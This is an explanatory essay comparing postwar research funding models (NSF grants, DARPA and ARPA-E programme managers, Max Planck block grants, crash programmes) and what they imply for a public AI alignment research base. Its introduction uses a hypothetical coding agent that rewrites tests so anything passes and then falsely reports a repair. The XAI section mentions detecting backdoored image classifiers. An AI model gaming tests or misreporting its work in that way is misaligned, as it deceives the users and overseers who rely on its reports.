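# What postwar research funding models imply for building a large public alignment research base

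## What are mission agencies, block grants and investigator-led grants?

Research funding models are the ways governments and foundations pay scientists. Three have dominated since 1945. A mission agency is a public body that funds research toward a practical goal, such as defending a country or curing disease, and chooses the topics itself. A block grant, also called core funding, is money that an institute receives for several years and divides among its own researchers. An investigator-led grant pays for work that a scientist proposes, usually after other scientists have compared the proposal with competing ones, a process called peer review.

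Anyone who wants to fund research on the safety of advanced AI has to choose among mission agencies, block grants and investigator-led grants, or combine them.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Suppose a programmer tells an AI coding agent to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that anything passes. A training process that rewards passing the tests rewards both. Alignment researchers look for ways to train and check the agent so that it repairs the program, even when the program is too long or too strange for any human to check.

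Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that causes its behaviour. A model is a very large collection of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote out the rules it follows. Suppose the coding agent reports that it repaired the program when it only changed the tests. An interpretability researcher might record the model's internal activity during true and false reports, look for a pattern that differs between them, and then suppress that pattern to see whether the reports change. Without the last step, the researcher cannot tell whether the pattern causes the false reports or merely accompanies them.

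Frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, do a good deal of this work. A public research base would consist of the researchers, institutes, tools and published results that governments or philanthropists pay for and that do not belong to those companies. A university group with its own computers would count, as would a freely available method for catching false reports. A company's safety team would not, however good its papers, because the company decides what the team studies and may publish.

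### One laboratory, three kinds of money

Ten people in a hypothetical university laboratory want to know whether an AI model's explanation of its answer matches the computation that produced the answer. The head of the laboratory, Brandt, needs money for salaries and computer time.

She could write a proposal to a body like the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research across the sciences. George Mazuzan, the agency's former historian, writes in *The National Science Foundation* that applicants in its first years had to describe the intended research, its procedures and the available facilities, and include biographical information on the researchers and a budget. A university official also had to sign, because the university formally received the grant. A programme officer then sent the proposal to outside scientists, who reviewed it by post or in a panel. The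 officer often had to choose between proposals that seemed equally good because there wasn't enough money to fund them all. Under this model, Brandt chooses the question, but she must first persuade her peers that it is a good one. She also chooses whom to hire. The money lasts as long as the project, usually a few years, and funders rarely stop a project midway. When it ends, she writes a new proposal, and reviewers consider both the new plan and the results of the last project.

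A mission agency would treat Brandt differently. The best-known example is DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Seven Recent Developments in US Science Funding* (Aspen Economic Strategy Group, 2023) outlines how it works. About 100 programme managers, on five-year appointments, each design one or more programmes, invite proposals for the parts, select the teams and supervise them to the end. A programme typically runs for three to five years, and teams receive money around six months after they apply. A manager might already have decided that the agency needs a working detector of false explanations within four years, and Brandt could bid to build one component. The manager would choose which other laboratories work alongside hers, and could cut her part if a rival's method did better.

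Mission agencies do use this power, or try to. MIT engineers began Whirlwind, a digital computer for the US Navy, in the 1940s as a two-year project with a budget of $875,000. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the estimated cost had reached almost $3 million by 1947, and two years later the project was taking nearly 65 per cent of the mathematics research budget at the Navy's research office. The office planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. The project survived because the Air Force wanted the machine for air defence, and Whirlwind became the first general-purpose digital computer to work in real time. When a project is cancelled, there is usually no such evidence of whether the decision was a mistake.

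The third possibility is that Brandt works in an institute with a block grant. At Germany's Max Planck institutes, leading researchers define their own subjects and have a free hand in choosing staff, which the Max Planck Society calls the Harnack principle. The government funds the institute without ever seeing a proposal about AI explanations. If Brandt directs the institute, she can decide alone to put ten people on the question. Otherwise, she has to convince a director. Her money lasts for years and she can reasonably expect more. Reviewers judge the institute's work as a whole, so one failed project matters little. The danger is that a director may have poor judgement and nobody outside may notice for a long time.

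| | Mission agency | Block grant | Investigator-led grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The programme manager | The institute's director and researchers | The scientist, if reviewers approve |
| Who chooses the people? | The manager picks the teams; each team picks its members | The institute | The scientist |
| How long does the money last? | Three to five years for a typical DARPA programme | Several years, often with renewal | The length of the project, usually a few years |
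| Who can stop the work? | The programme manager, during the programme | The institute at any time; the funder mainly at a review | The funder, mostly by refusing the next grant |
| What counts at renewal? | Progress towards the agency's goal | The record of the whole institute | The new proposal and the results of the last |

The columns compare one kind of funder, the mission agency, with two ways of giving out money, block grants and investigator-led grants. A mission agency can use either, but the first column describes one that runs its own programmes through managers.

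### Where the models came from

Before the Second World War, American universities got their research money mainly from donors and private foundations, according to the historian Alma Steingart in Columbia Magazine's *A Brief History of Science Funding*. The war brought in the federal government, through the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could keep the benefits of wartime research in peacetime. Bush replied with *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), which is still the usual starting point for arguments about public money and scientific freedom.

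Bush argued that new products and treatments rest on new principles, which scientists find through basic research. He defined this as work "without thought of practical ends". Some of it will prove very useful, but nobody can predict which part. He thought industry would not pay enough for research with such uncertain returns, and government departments with other business to run would neglect it because they are under constant pressure to produce something tangible. He therefore wanted an independent agency whose only job was to pay scientists in universities and research institutes to work on "subjects of their own choice".

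Bush's argument depends on research being unpredictable. If nobody can tell in advance which line of work will prove useful, an official who selects topics has no advantage over the scientists and does harm by narrowing the search. Bush gave examples, including the physicists who had been exploring the atomic nucleus before the war and then led the development of radar. But he was advocating for a bill, and he did not compare one way of funding research with another. He also made an exception for developing discoveries that had already been made. Government coordination had brought penicillin from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the usual time, and he thought it very effective for that kind of work.

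Bush asked for stable funds, with commitments of five years or longer, and for an agency without laboratories of its own. He wanted the institutions receiving the money to keep control of "policy, personnel, and the method and scope of the research", a condition he called "of the utmost importance". His model is closer to a block grant than to the competition between individual proposals that American scientists came to know.

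Five years of political dispute separated Bush's proposal from the creation of the NSF. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had been introducing bills since 1942 for a science agency that would fund applied as well as basic research, spread its money across the country and answer to elected officials. Bush, who wanted scientists in charge, arranged for another senator to introduce a rival bill. In 1947 Congress passed a version in which a part-time board, with scientists in the majority, would appoint the director, and President Truman vetoed it as "divorced from control by the people". The law he signed on 10 May 1950 created the NSF with a director and a 24-member board, all appointed by the president.

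Other agencies had meanwhile taken over much of research funding. The Office of Naval Research was established by law on 1 August 1946 to encourage research for the sake of naval power and national security. Mazuzan writes that it also funded a wide range of unclassified basic research with little bearing on the Navy, let scientists publish the results, and pioneered the use of eminent scientists to evaluate projects. The NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, had been the office's chief scientist, and he recruited all but one of his principal staff from it. Peer-reviewed grants for scientists' own ideas therefore owe a good deal to a military agency, although they now look like the opposite of mission funding.

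The NSF began small. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, reports that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission controlled 90 per cent of the $1 billion federal research budget in 1949–50. Bush had proposed $33.5 million for his foundation's first year, but the NSF got $225,000 to set itself up and then $3.5 million for its first real budget. Its staff chose to give grants for individual projects, as most private foundations and the Public Health Service did, because they thought this would best encourage good research while covering all the sciences. The board approved the first 28 grants in February 1952, according to the NSF.

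Medical research grew much faster. In 1946 the National Institute of Health, part of the Public Health Service, extended its cancer institute's grants programme to every field it covered. The programme grew from just over $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957 (Harden, 1987, *A Short History of NIH, 1887-1987*). The agency's whole budget rose from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966, and inflation accounts for only a small part of that. Officials had learned that Congress gave money more readily to institutes named after diseases, so the agency, by then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), created more of them. Congress in effect chose which diseases to fund, while panels of fellow scientists still judged the applications within each institute's field.

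The programme-manager model began as a response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The US Secretary of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) on 7 February 1958. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists its first tasks as space technology, defence against ballistic missiles, and solid propellants. Its charter was much wider, and the journalist Sharon Weinberger stresses in Engelsberg Ideas' *The endless frontier* (2021) that the agency could work on any research the Pentagon's leaders assigned to it. Alarm over Sputnik also expanded investigator-led funding, nearly tripling the NSF's budget to about $133 million for 1959.

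Block funding began before the postwar period. Britain set up a Medical Research Committee in 1913 with money from the National Insurance Act, and UKRI's *History of MRC* describes how the committee started its own research programmes and ran specialist units while also funding outside researchers. It became the Medical Research Council (MRC) by royal charter on 1 April 1920, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by the Medical Research Council*. The Max Planck Society succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in 1948. Its *Profile and vision* reports 85 institutes and facilities and a 2026 budget of €2.2 billion, half from the federal government and half from the German states.

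### Real funders mix the models

Few of these organisations used only one form of funding. At its centenary, the MRC spent about half its budget on its own units and institutes and half on competitive grants, as Times Higher Education reported in *One hundred years of gratitude for the MRC*. Two years after its founding, ARPA gave Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania four-year renewable contracts for interdisciplinary materials science laboratories, and it added nine more around the country. Those contracts look much more like block grants than like a programme with a deadline. According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, chooses scientists instead of projects and gives them flexible funding for seven years at a time while they stay at their own universities. That puts it somewhere between a block grant and an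 investigator-led one.

This mixing makes history harder to use as evidence, because knowing that DARPA or the MRC funded a discovery is not enough to identify which model produced it. A fair comparison requires finding out which kind of money the scientists had.

### Well specified and poorly specified problems

The models are also used for different kinds of problems. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth by the end of the decade. The task was very hard, but everyone could agree on what counted as success. Engineers could divide it into parts such as rockets, guidance and life support, set numerical targets for each, and tell at any time roughly how far they had to go.

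Understanding the brain, by contrast, is a poorly specified problem, meaning that experts do not agree on what a solution would look like or how to measure progress. One neuroscientist may want a complete map of the connections between nerve cells, another a simulation that behaves like the real thing, and a third a short theory that explains why people remember and forget. A fourth may not care about any of these unless they help doctors treat dementia. A team could reach one of these worthwhile goals and make little progress on the others. No one can say whether the field is a tenth or half of the way to understanding the brain.

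A problem's difficulty doesn't determine which kind it is, and a problem can change from one kind to the other. By the time the American government took up penicillin, scientists had identified the substance and knew that it worked. The remaining job was to make a great deal of it, and anyone could measure progress by counting the doses.

Poorly specified problems cause trouble for each type of funder at a different stage. A mission agency's programme manager has to set a goal before the work starts, and may commit several laboratories to the wrong one. A panel reviewing investigator-led grants has to agree that a proposal is promising when its members disagree about what would count as an answer. An institute with a block grant can begin without settling on a goal or what would count as an answer, but its reviewers, years later, have no agreed way to tell patient work from aimless work.

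## How did ARPA-style agencies work, and what did they achieve?

DARPA contributed to the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, and other parts of the US government have tried to copy it. HSARPA, for homeland security, dates from 2002. IARPA, for the intelligence agencies, followed a few years later, and ARPA-E, for energy, received its first money in 2009. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E share: a flexible organisation, programmes designed by their managers, the managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and active management of those projects. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by a National Academies committee that Azoulay and all three colleagues had sat on or advised, singled out similar features and warned that having them does not ensure success.

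### How a programme runs

The flexibility is mostly freedom from the parent department. ARPA-E's director reports straight to the Secretary of Energy. A DARPA programme manager usually needs approval from only two people, an office director and the head of the agency. Both agencies can hire outside civil service rules, so they recruit quickly and pay more, and they can write contracts on unusual terms when an ordinary grant doesn't fit. HSARPA had the people without the freedom. Former DARPA managers staffed it at the start, but the Department of Homeland Security never let it operate independently, as an MIT lecturer recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?*

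Programme managers design their own programmes, though the ideas often come from elsewhere. In *ARPA*, a set of lecture slides, Fuchs quotes a DARPA manager on how work on silicon-germanium chips began. An engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a chart with two data points suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties predictably. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. The engineer got a small exploratory grant. Meanwhile the manager rang a contact at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million.

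ARPA-E is more formal. A new programme director, the agency's term for a programme manager, has a three-year contract and may spend up to half of it designing a single programme. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe BEEST, a $35 million programme from 2010 that set out to make batteries good enough for electric cars. It aimed for a battery system that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, at a time when lithium-ion systems cost $800 to $1,200.

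Applicants first send ARPA-E a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and applicants can respond to the reviewers' criticisms. This resembles peer review at the NSF, but the scores don't determine which proposals win. The programme director reads all the material and recommends winners to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

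BEEST received 74 full proposals, and its director chose winners from across the range of review scores. (Goldstein and Kearney count nine winners in one place and ten funded teams in another.) The winners included teams working on new electrode materials, cheaper manufacturing and batteries without lithium. The director can tell whether a programme already has three similar proposals, but a reviewer who has read only half a dozen can't.

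After funding begins, each ARPA-E team reports every quarter, and directors often revise milestones, budgets and schedules in response. According to Azoulay and colleagues, directors expanded projects more often than they cut them. Teams with good quarterly ratings tended to get more money, and teams that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose their project.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four elements work best together. A director who can stop a project can take a chance on a doubtful one, while a funder that takes the same chance but has to wait three years may waste the money. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by adopting the elements separately and comparing the results. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the combination puts a great deal of trust in individuals who will probably have left before anyone knows whether their programmes worked,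 and whose careers may not suffer if a programme fails.

### Licklider's computing office

The most famous evidence for the model comes from the Information Processing Techniques Office, which operated very differently from BEEST. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, set it up in 1962. President Kennedy had called for better command and control of the armed forces, and computers were an obvious way to help. Ruina wanted the office to work on the more basic problems of computing and let the military uses follow.

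He gave it to J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who in 1960 had published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis". Computers at the time mostly did numerical calculation. Licklider wanted people to work with them interactively, and to use them to think and to communicate with each other. He had no cost target, deadline, or numerical measure of success. The office kept to his idea for the rest of the decade, partly because each director could choose the next. Ivan Sutherland, who took over in 1964, concentrated on graphics, and Robert Taylor, from 1966, on networks.

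The office spent $15 million on computing in 1965, far more than other agencies such as the Office of Naval Research. It used no outside peer review. Taylor could not remember ever funding one person's work, and he thought such people could find money elsewhere. The office instead made large multi-year grants to a few centres, notably MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It could concentrate its money this way because, unlike the NSF, it did not have to spread grants around the country. It brought its researchers together every year to present and argue about their results, and held separate conferences for their graduate students.

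Its largest early commitment was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The main aim was time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. MIT already had such a system, designed with an NSF grant. Project MAC first expanded it, then built a more ambitious one, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Multics was not finished until 1969, the year Bell Laboratories withdrew because it no longer expected a commercial product soon. Two frustrated Bell researchers, Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, then wrote a much simpler system, Unix. By the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe offered time-sharing.

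ARPA's first computer network, the ARPANET, had 4 nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later, and the internet grew out of it. ARPA and NASA also paid for Douglas Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute, which produced the mouse and the first on-screen windows. Xerox built on Engelbart's work, Apple borrowed from Xerox, and Microsoft Windows followed.

The office also helped to establish computer science as an academic field. The National Research Council counts 6 computer science departments at American universities in 1965, 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. Universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. The NSF also contributed to this growth. It had spent $66 million on university computing centres by 1970, and another $12.3 million between 1968 and 1970 on training, curricula and computer-assisted teaching. ARPA built a few very strong groups, while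 the NSF helped many ordinary universities to teach the subject. ARPA's graduates generally could not expect ARPA money for the same work at their next university, so they took its ideas and tools into other settings. The National Research Council thinks this may have spread the research faster, although ARPA probably didn't intend it.

These examples are selected successes, and the National Research Council concedes that quantifying the benefits of federal computing research is difficult, if not impossible. Still, the office, whose budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970, concentrated its funding in a handful of places, and much of modern computing came out of them, too much to reasonably attribute to luck.

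Licklider's office had flexibility, managers with ideas of their own and discretion over selection, but very little active management, so it is unclear which funding model its success supports. The National Research Council stresses the office's "light touch" and contrasts it with ordinary defence contracts, where officials monitored the work closely and held researchers to a specification. A laboratory head like Brandt, at MIT in 1965, would have had several years of money, a broad theme and freedom to decide her laboratory's day-to-day work. That is close to a block grant, except that an expert at the agency had picked her laboratory because of its subject. The ARPANET was closer to the textbook ARPA model. An industrial contractor built it to demonstrate principles that researchers had worked out during the 1960s, so the tightly defined contract followed years of looser funding.

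### Military relevance and milestones

In 1969, prompted by the mood around the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from paying for research without a direct relationship to "a specific military function". The law was short-lived, and some managers dealt with it by rewriting their project descriptions, but its effect on the funding climate lasted longer. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, and Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science fell to a two-decade low in 1975.

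Licklider returned to run his old office at DARPA in 1974 and found it changed. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, introduced more formal management and wanted practical results. When Licklider left, DARPA struggled to find a successor. Much of the agency's basic computing research moved to the NSF.

The stricter period still produced some of the best work. Robert Kahn joined DARPA in 1972 and, working with Vinton Cerf, developed the protocols that let separate networks exchange data, which became the basis of the internet. The project had a clear technical goal and built on a decade of exploratory research. The National Research Council makes a similar point about the period as a whole, noting that the 1960s had produced many ideas ready for a large-scale trial. But after becoming head of the computing office in 1979, Kahn made restoring its basic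 research budget a priority.

In the 1980s DARPA turned to industrial competitiveness and to large programmes such as the Strategic Computing Initiative, and in the 1990s it went back to earlier-stage work. Its second sharp shift came under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted to move discoveries into military use. He relied heavily on "go/no-go" milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them. In his first few years the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half while its total budget stayed level, a large loss for university departments that had grown with the agency's funding.

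Nobody has measured what the lost university work would have produced. Comparing DARPA's eras by their famous inventions is also hard, because Licklider started when digital hardware had just become reliable and almost nobody had explored what else to do with it, whereas Heilmeier and Tether took over a mature field. The history does show that the agency's character depends on its director and on Congress, and can change within a couple of years. Researchers who build a laboratory around such a funder are exposed to those changes.

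### What the ARPA-E studies found

ARPA-E offers better data than DARPA because it collects peer reviews but lets its directors disregard them. Goldstein and Kearney used its internal records to compare the reviews with the directors' decisions. They had 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each, and 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average score. If the director had funded ten projects, they treated every proposal ranked below tenth as one that ordinary peer review would have rejected. By this measure, peer review would have rejected 55 per cent of the finished projects. If directors had ignored the scores entirely, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent, the overall rejection rate, so their choices were somewhat related to the reviewers' opinions.

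Among proposals with the same average score, the directors preferred those that reviewers disagreed about. One enthusiastic review helped a proposal, and one hostile review did it little harm. The directors also chose proposals that reviewers described as "creative" more often than the scores would predict. If novel ideas tend to divide experts, the directors were correcting for the caution of peer review, as they are meant to under the ARPA model.

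The projects that scored below the line performed about as well as the others, except that those with one very bad review were 14 percentage points less likely to apply for a patent. Goldstein and Kearney measured performance by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Across all the finished projects, 45 per cent had published something and 42 per cent had applied for a patent.

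This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 165 projects, the estimates are rough. For patent applications, the data fit anything from about 20 percentage points worse to about 25 points better. The longest-running projects had started only six years earlier. The study compares two groups of projects that directors had already approved, so it doesn't show that directors choose better than panels. ARPA-E never funded the high-scoring proposals its directors turned down, and nobody knows how those would have done. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies that have ARPA-E funding.

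In a second comparison, reported by Azoulay and colleagues, Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti (2018) found that ARPA-E awards led to patents more often than similar awards elsewhere in the Department of Energy, and to publications at least as often. They were also more likely to produce both. The rest of the department divides its awards sharply between basic and applied research, and ARPA-E seems to do well with work that falls between the two. The comparison can't separate the effect of the management model from the effects of the topics or of the people who apply to an agency with a reputation for boldness.

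According to AAU (2026), a university lobby group whose members receive ARPA-E grants, the agency had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects by March 2026, and those projects had attracted about $15.2 billion in private investment. Investors might have backed some of the teams anyway. ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, and it would take decades to judge whether it had succeeded, even if everything went well.

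### Three conditions for using the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model suits some problems and not others, and they set out three conditions.

The funder needs a mission that breaks down into measurable goals and sub-goals. ARPA-E's GRIDS programme, also from 2010, funded ideas for storing grid electricity only if they could plausibly reach a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Applicants knew what to aim for, the director could check their progress, and the industry later adopted the figure as its own benchmark.

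The technology should also be young. In one model, performance follows an S-shaped curve as research effort accumulates, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An ARPA-style agency is suited to the bottom of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have worked on it. It is a poor choice for refining a mature product or for pure science with no intended use.

Finally, something must be stopping the market from developing the technology. A new energy device may need an expensive demonstration plant and then has to compete immediately with established suppliers. Defence companies may have to keep a product secret and so can't sell it elsewhere. Drugs are different because start-ups take them through early trials and large companies routinely buy the promising ones.

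The authors doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, the large US effort to understand the human brain, because it does not meet the first condition. A programme manager would have no measure by which to judge the projects. The same objection would apply to any poorly specified problem.

The objection is strong against active management but much weaker against the rest of the model. A manager who has to decide after a year which projects to stop, with no agreed measure, will either guess or invent a measure and reward the teams that do well on it. Licklider's goal had no measure either, but he had a strong opinion about where computing should go, a few excellent groups, and a way to see whether the pieces worked, since anyone could sit at a terminal and see whether time-sharing was usable. The authors note that DARPA in the 1960s bet on the right people and left milestones for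 later. So the first condition may apply only to the later, stricter version of DARPA.

Azoulay and colleagues also inferred the conditions from how the two agencies operate, without comparing programmes that met them with programmes that didn't. Other writers would add a buyer to the list. In the same discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, a former technology executive asks what would take the place of the Defense Department, which often buys what DARPA's research makes possible. Azoulay and colleagues think the clear mission matters more, since DARPA still influences products such as computers and microprocessors even though the military is now a small customer for them.

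### The Explainable AI programme

DARPA has already tried the ARPA model on a problem close to interpretability. It formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's public toolkit. Machine-learning systems were becoming accurate enough for military use, but their users could not tell why a system had reached an answer or when to distrust it.

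In the programme, some teams built systems that could explain themselves, others studied the psychology of explanation, and evaluators tested the results on two kinds of task. In one, a system recommends something to an analyst, for example by picking out an image. In the other, an autonomous vehicle or robot explains its actions to its operator.

DARPA backed several technical approaches to explainable AI at once. Turek's July 2021 slides for DARPA, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list three. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features a person could follow. Others used more structured models that were easier to understand from the start. The rest left the original system alone, fed it many inputs, and fitted a simpler model that roughly imitated its behaviour. BEEST also backed several approaches at once.

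The programme produced some useful techniques. One compared the parts of an image behind a network's decision with the evidence the network had relied on in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. This raised accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The gain was small but interesting, because DARPA had initially assumed that explainable systems would be less accurate. A Carnegie Mellon team built a tool for finding image classifiers that an attacker had secretly trained to fail when an image contains a particular trigger. In September 2020 a person using the tool outperformed the automated detectors of the time.

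The programme's most distinctive feature was its user studies, which involved 12,700 people, about 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most valuable when the system was wrong. Reading explanations took mental effort, which could make performance worse. Letting users advise the system raised their trust much more than explanations did. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the contractor teams, concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation, which suggests that a general method will be hard to find.

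The programme clearly met one of the three conditions, because the technology was young. It is harder to say whether companies would have done the work without DARPA, though GE Healthcare was interested enough to join one of the projects. The programme also needed a measurable goal, but "understanding a neural network" has no agreed measure, so DARPA instead measured whether users understood the system, trusted it appropriately and did their job better. This made the programme manageable but changed the question, since a user can like and trust an explanation that is false.

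In one of the more successful studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them why an algorithm had or hadn't diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests they had learned something about the algorithm. But someone who can predict what a system will do on familiar images may still not know how it works inside or what it will do when the images change.

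The programme ended before researchers developed most of the methods they use in 2026 to trace and alter the computations inside large language models, so its results are weak evidence of how well those methods work. It is useful here as an example of what a capable mission agency does with a vague goal.

Turek's slides end with a harder version of the same difficulty, how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as when every option will cause harm. He proposed giving a set of scenarios to trusted human decision-makers, describing the spread of their choices statistically, and scoring an AI system by how closely its choices match. A programme manager could use such a score to set a milestone, but it would measure agreement with the people DARPA had picked, so its usefulness would depend on picking the right people.

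## What happened when governments launched crash programmes on problems not yet understood?

A crash programme is a large, fast, centrally directed effort to reach one stated goal by a deadline. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety usually have the atomic bomb in mind, and sometimes the Apollo Moon landings. Both succeeded, and in both cases scientists had answered the main scientific questions before the government spent most of the money. US officials later ran two large programmes without that advantage, one to find viruses that cause human cancer and one to build intelligent machines, and neither reached its goal.

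### What the wartime programmes started with

The atomic bomb began as one project among dozens. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran from 1941, spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, including work on radar, rockets, explosives and medicines. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put that at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, or ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had been investing in research. Their history relies partly on accounts by people who ran the agency and who, they warn, had their own policies to promote.

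OSRD mostly left basic research alone. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped lead it, thought that work should be done before a crisis. Physicists already knew how to transmit, reflect and receive radio waves. In 1940 British scientists brought over the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves, and a new laboratory at MIT spent the war using it to develop more than 100 radar systems. Alexander Fleming had already described penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929, and an Oxford team had purified the drug ten years later.

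Uranium was the most doubtful case. Scientists had split the atom and realised a chain reaction might be possible, but in 1940 OSRD's future leaders disagreed about whether this had any military use. They began with small contracts to measure the basic constants of fission, and asked physicists who were not deeply involved whether to expand the work. Even after those physicists recommended a much stronger effort, the work cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Further American and British experiments made a weapon look feasible, and in October 1941 President Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead.

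Researchers then worked simultaneously on five ways of making bomb material. Three separated the useful form of uranium from the rest, and two used different kinds of reactor to make plutonium. In 1942 the project's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any would work. They gave up on centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and on heavy-water reactors soon afterwards. OSRD had signed fission contracts worth $19 million by 1 May 1943, when it handed the work to the Army's Manhattan Project, whose job was to produce a weapon.

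In 1942 nobody knew which of the five methods would succeed, but everyone agreed on the goal. A plant would either make enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb or it wouldn't, and only one method had to work, so it made sense to pay for all five.

Where OSRD did depend on missing science, the results were poorer, even in projects that succeeded overall. Officials backed two routes to penicillin. Companies that grew it from mould had a production problem to solve, and by June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion units a month. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. Chemists trying to synthesise it first had to work out the structure of the molecule. Some promised results within months, but they had none by the time OSRD closed the project, although their work helped others develop new penicillins in the 1950s. For malaria, OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds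 in animals and 80 in people, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, which had been on sale before the war.

The armed forces helped sponsor the radar work and were also its customer. Officers helped choose the problems, and MIT's radar scientists went to the front to show crews how to use the equipment. By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar. Apollo's arrangement was even simpler, because NASA was building the spacecraft for itself. The programme also started from proven technology. A Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth six weeks before President Kennedy proposed the landing, and American engineers were already developing the large rocket engine they would need. NASA compared several routes to the Moon on paper and chose one in 1962.

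Gross and Sampat agree with earlier critics that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for problems like climate change, where millions of private buyers have to adopt the results. They think the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development as a whole is often a better comparison, since it pursued many goals for many users, but they recommend its approach mainly for emergencies.

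### The search for human cancer viruses

In 1964 the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, began a programme to find viruses that cause leukaemia in people, which it later widened to other cancers and called the Special Virus Cancer Program. Nobody had yet shown that a virus caused any human cancer, so the institute was organising a search for something that might not exist. The search was still reasonable, because researchers knew that viruses caused leukaemia in mice and tumours in chickens, and if a virus did the same in people, doctors might be able to vaccinate against it.

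The National Cancer Institute ran its search for cancer viruses mainly through contracts. Officials decided what the programme needed and paid laboratories to provide it. The National Cancer Act of 1971 then added $100 million to the institute's budget, which rose from $181 million to $378 million during Carl Baker's three years as director, according to his obituary in The Cancer Letter. In the 1972 fiscal year the virus programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000. Outside the programme, the institute gave virologists 100 grants averaging $70,000.

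Scientists outside the programme complained, and the institute's advisory board asked nine researchers, led by the geneticist Norton Zinder, to review it. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, published in March 1974, they found that the people reviewing contracts generally held generous contracts themselves. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and some highly qualified scientists could not get research materials because they were outside the programme. Zinder's committee thought the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" while its funding kept growing, so that it "seems to have become an end in itself".

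The committee wanted the institute to end every existing contract within three years, let anyone compete for the money, and give outside scientists a majority on the review groups. It did not want to close the programme or cut spending on cancer virology. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and reported that most scientists agreed. The advisory board accepted these conclusions.

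Better reviewers would have dealt with the conflicts of interest, but they would still have struggled to tell good contractors from bad ones, because a laboratory that looked for a human virus and found nothing might have been careless or there might have been nothing to find. In the bomb programme, by contrast, people could see within a year or two that a method was unproductive.

Around 1975, Mary Lasker, who had campaigned for the 1971 act, said in an oral history held by Columbia University that researchers believed they had found a human leukaemia virus, and that confirmation might take another six months. The best-known candidate of those years turned out to be a mixture of monkey and ape viruses that had contaminated the cultures. The programme never found a virus behind any of the common human cancers. The scientists whom Zinder's committee cited were partly right, because viruses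 do cause some cancers. Papillomaviruses cause almost all cervical cancer, but they are unrelated to the retroviruses on which the programme had concentrated. A German group linked them to cervical cancer in the 1980s.

### DARPA's attempt to build intelligent machines

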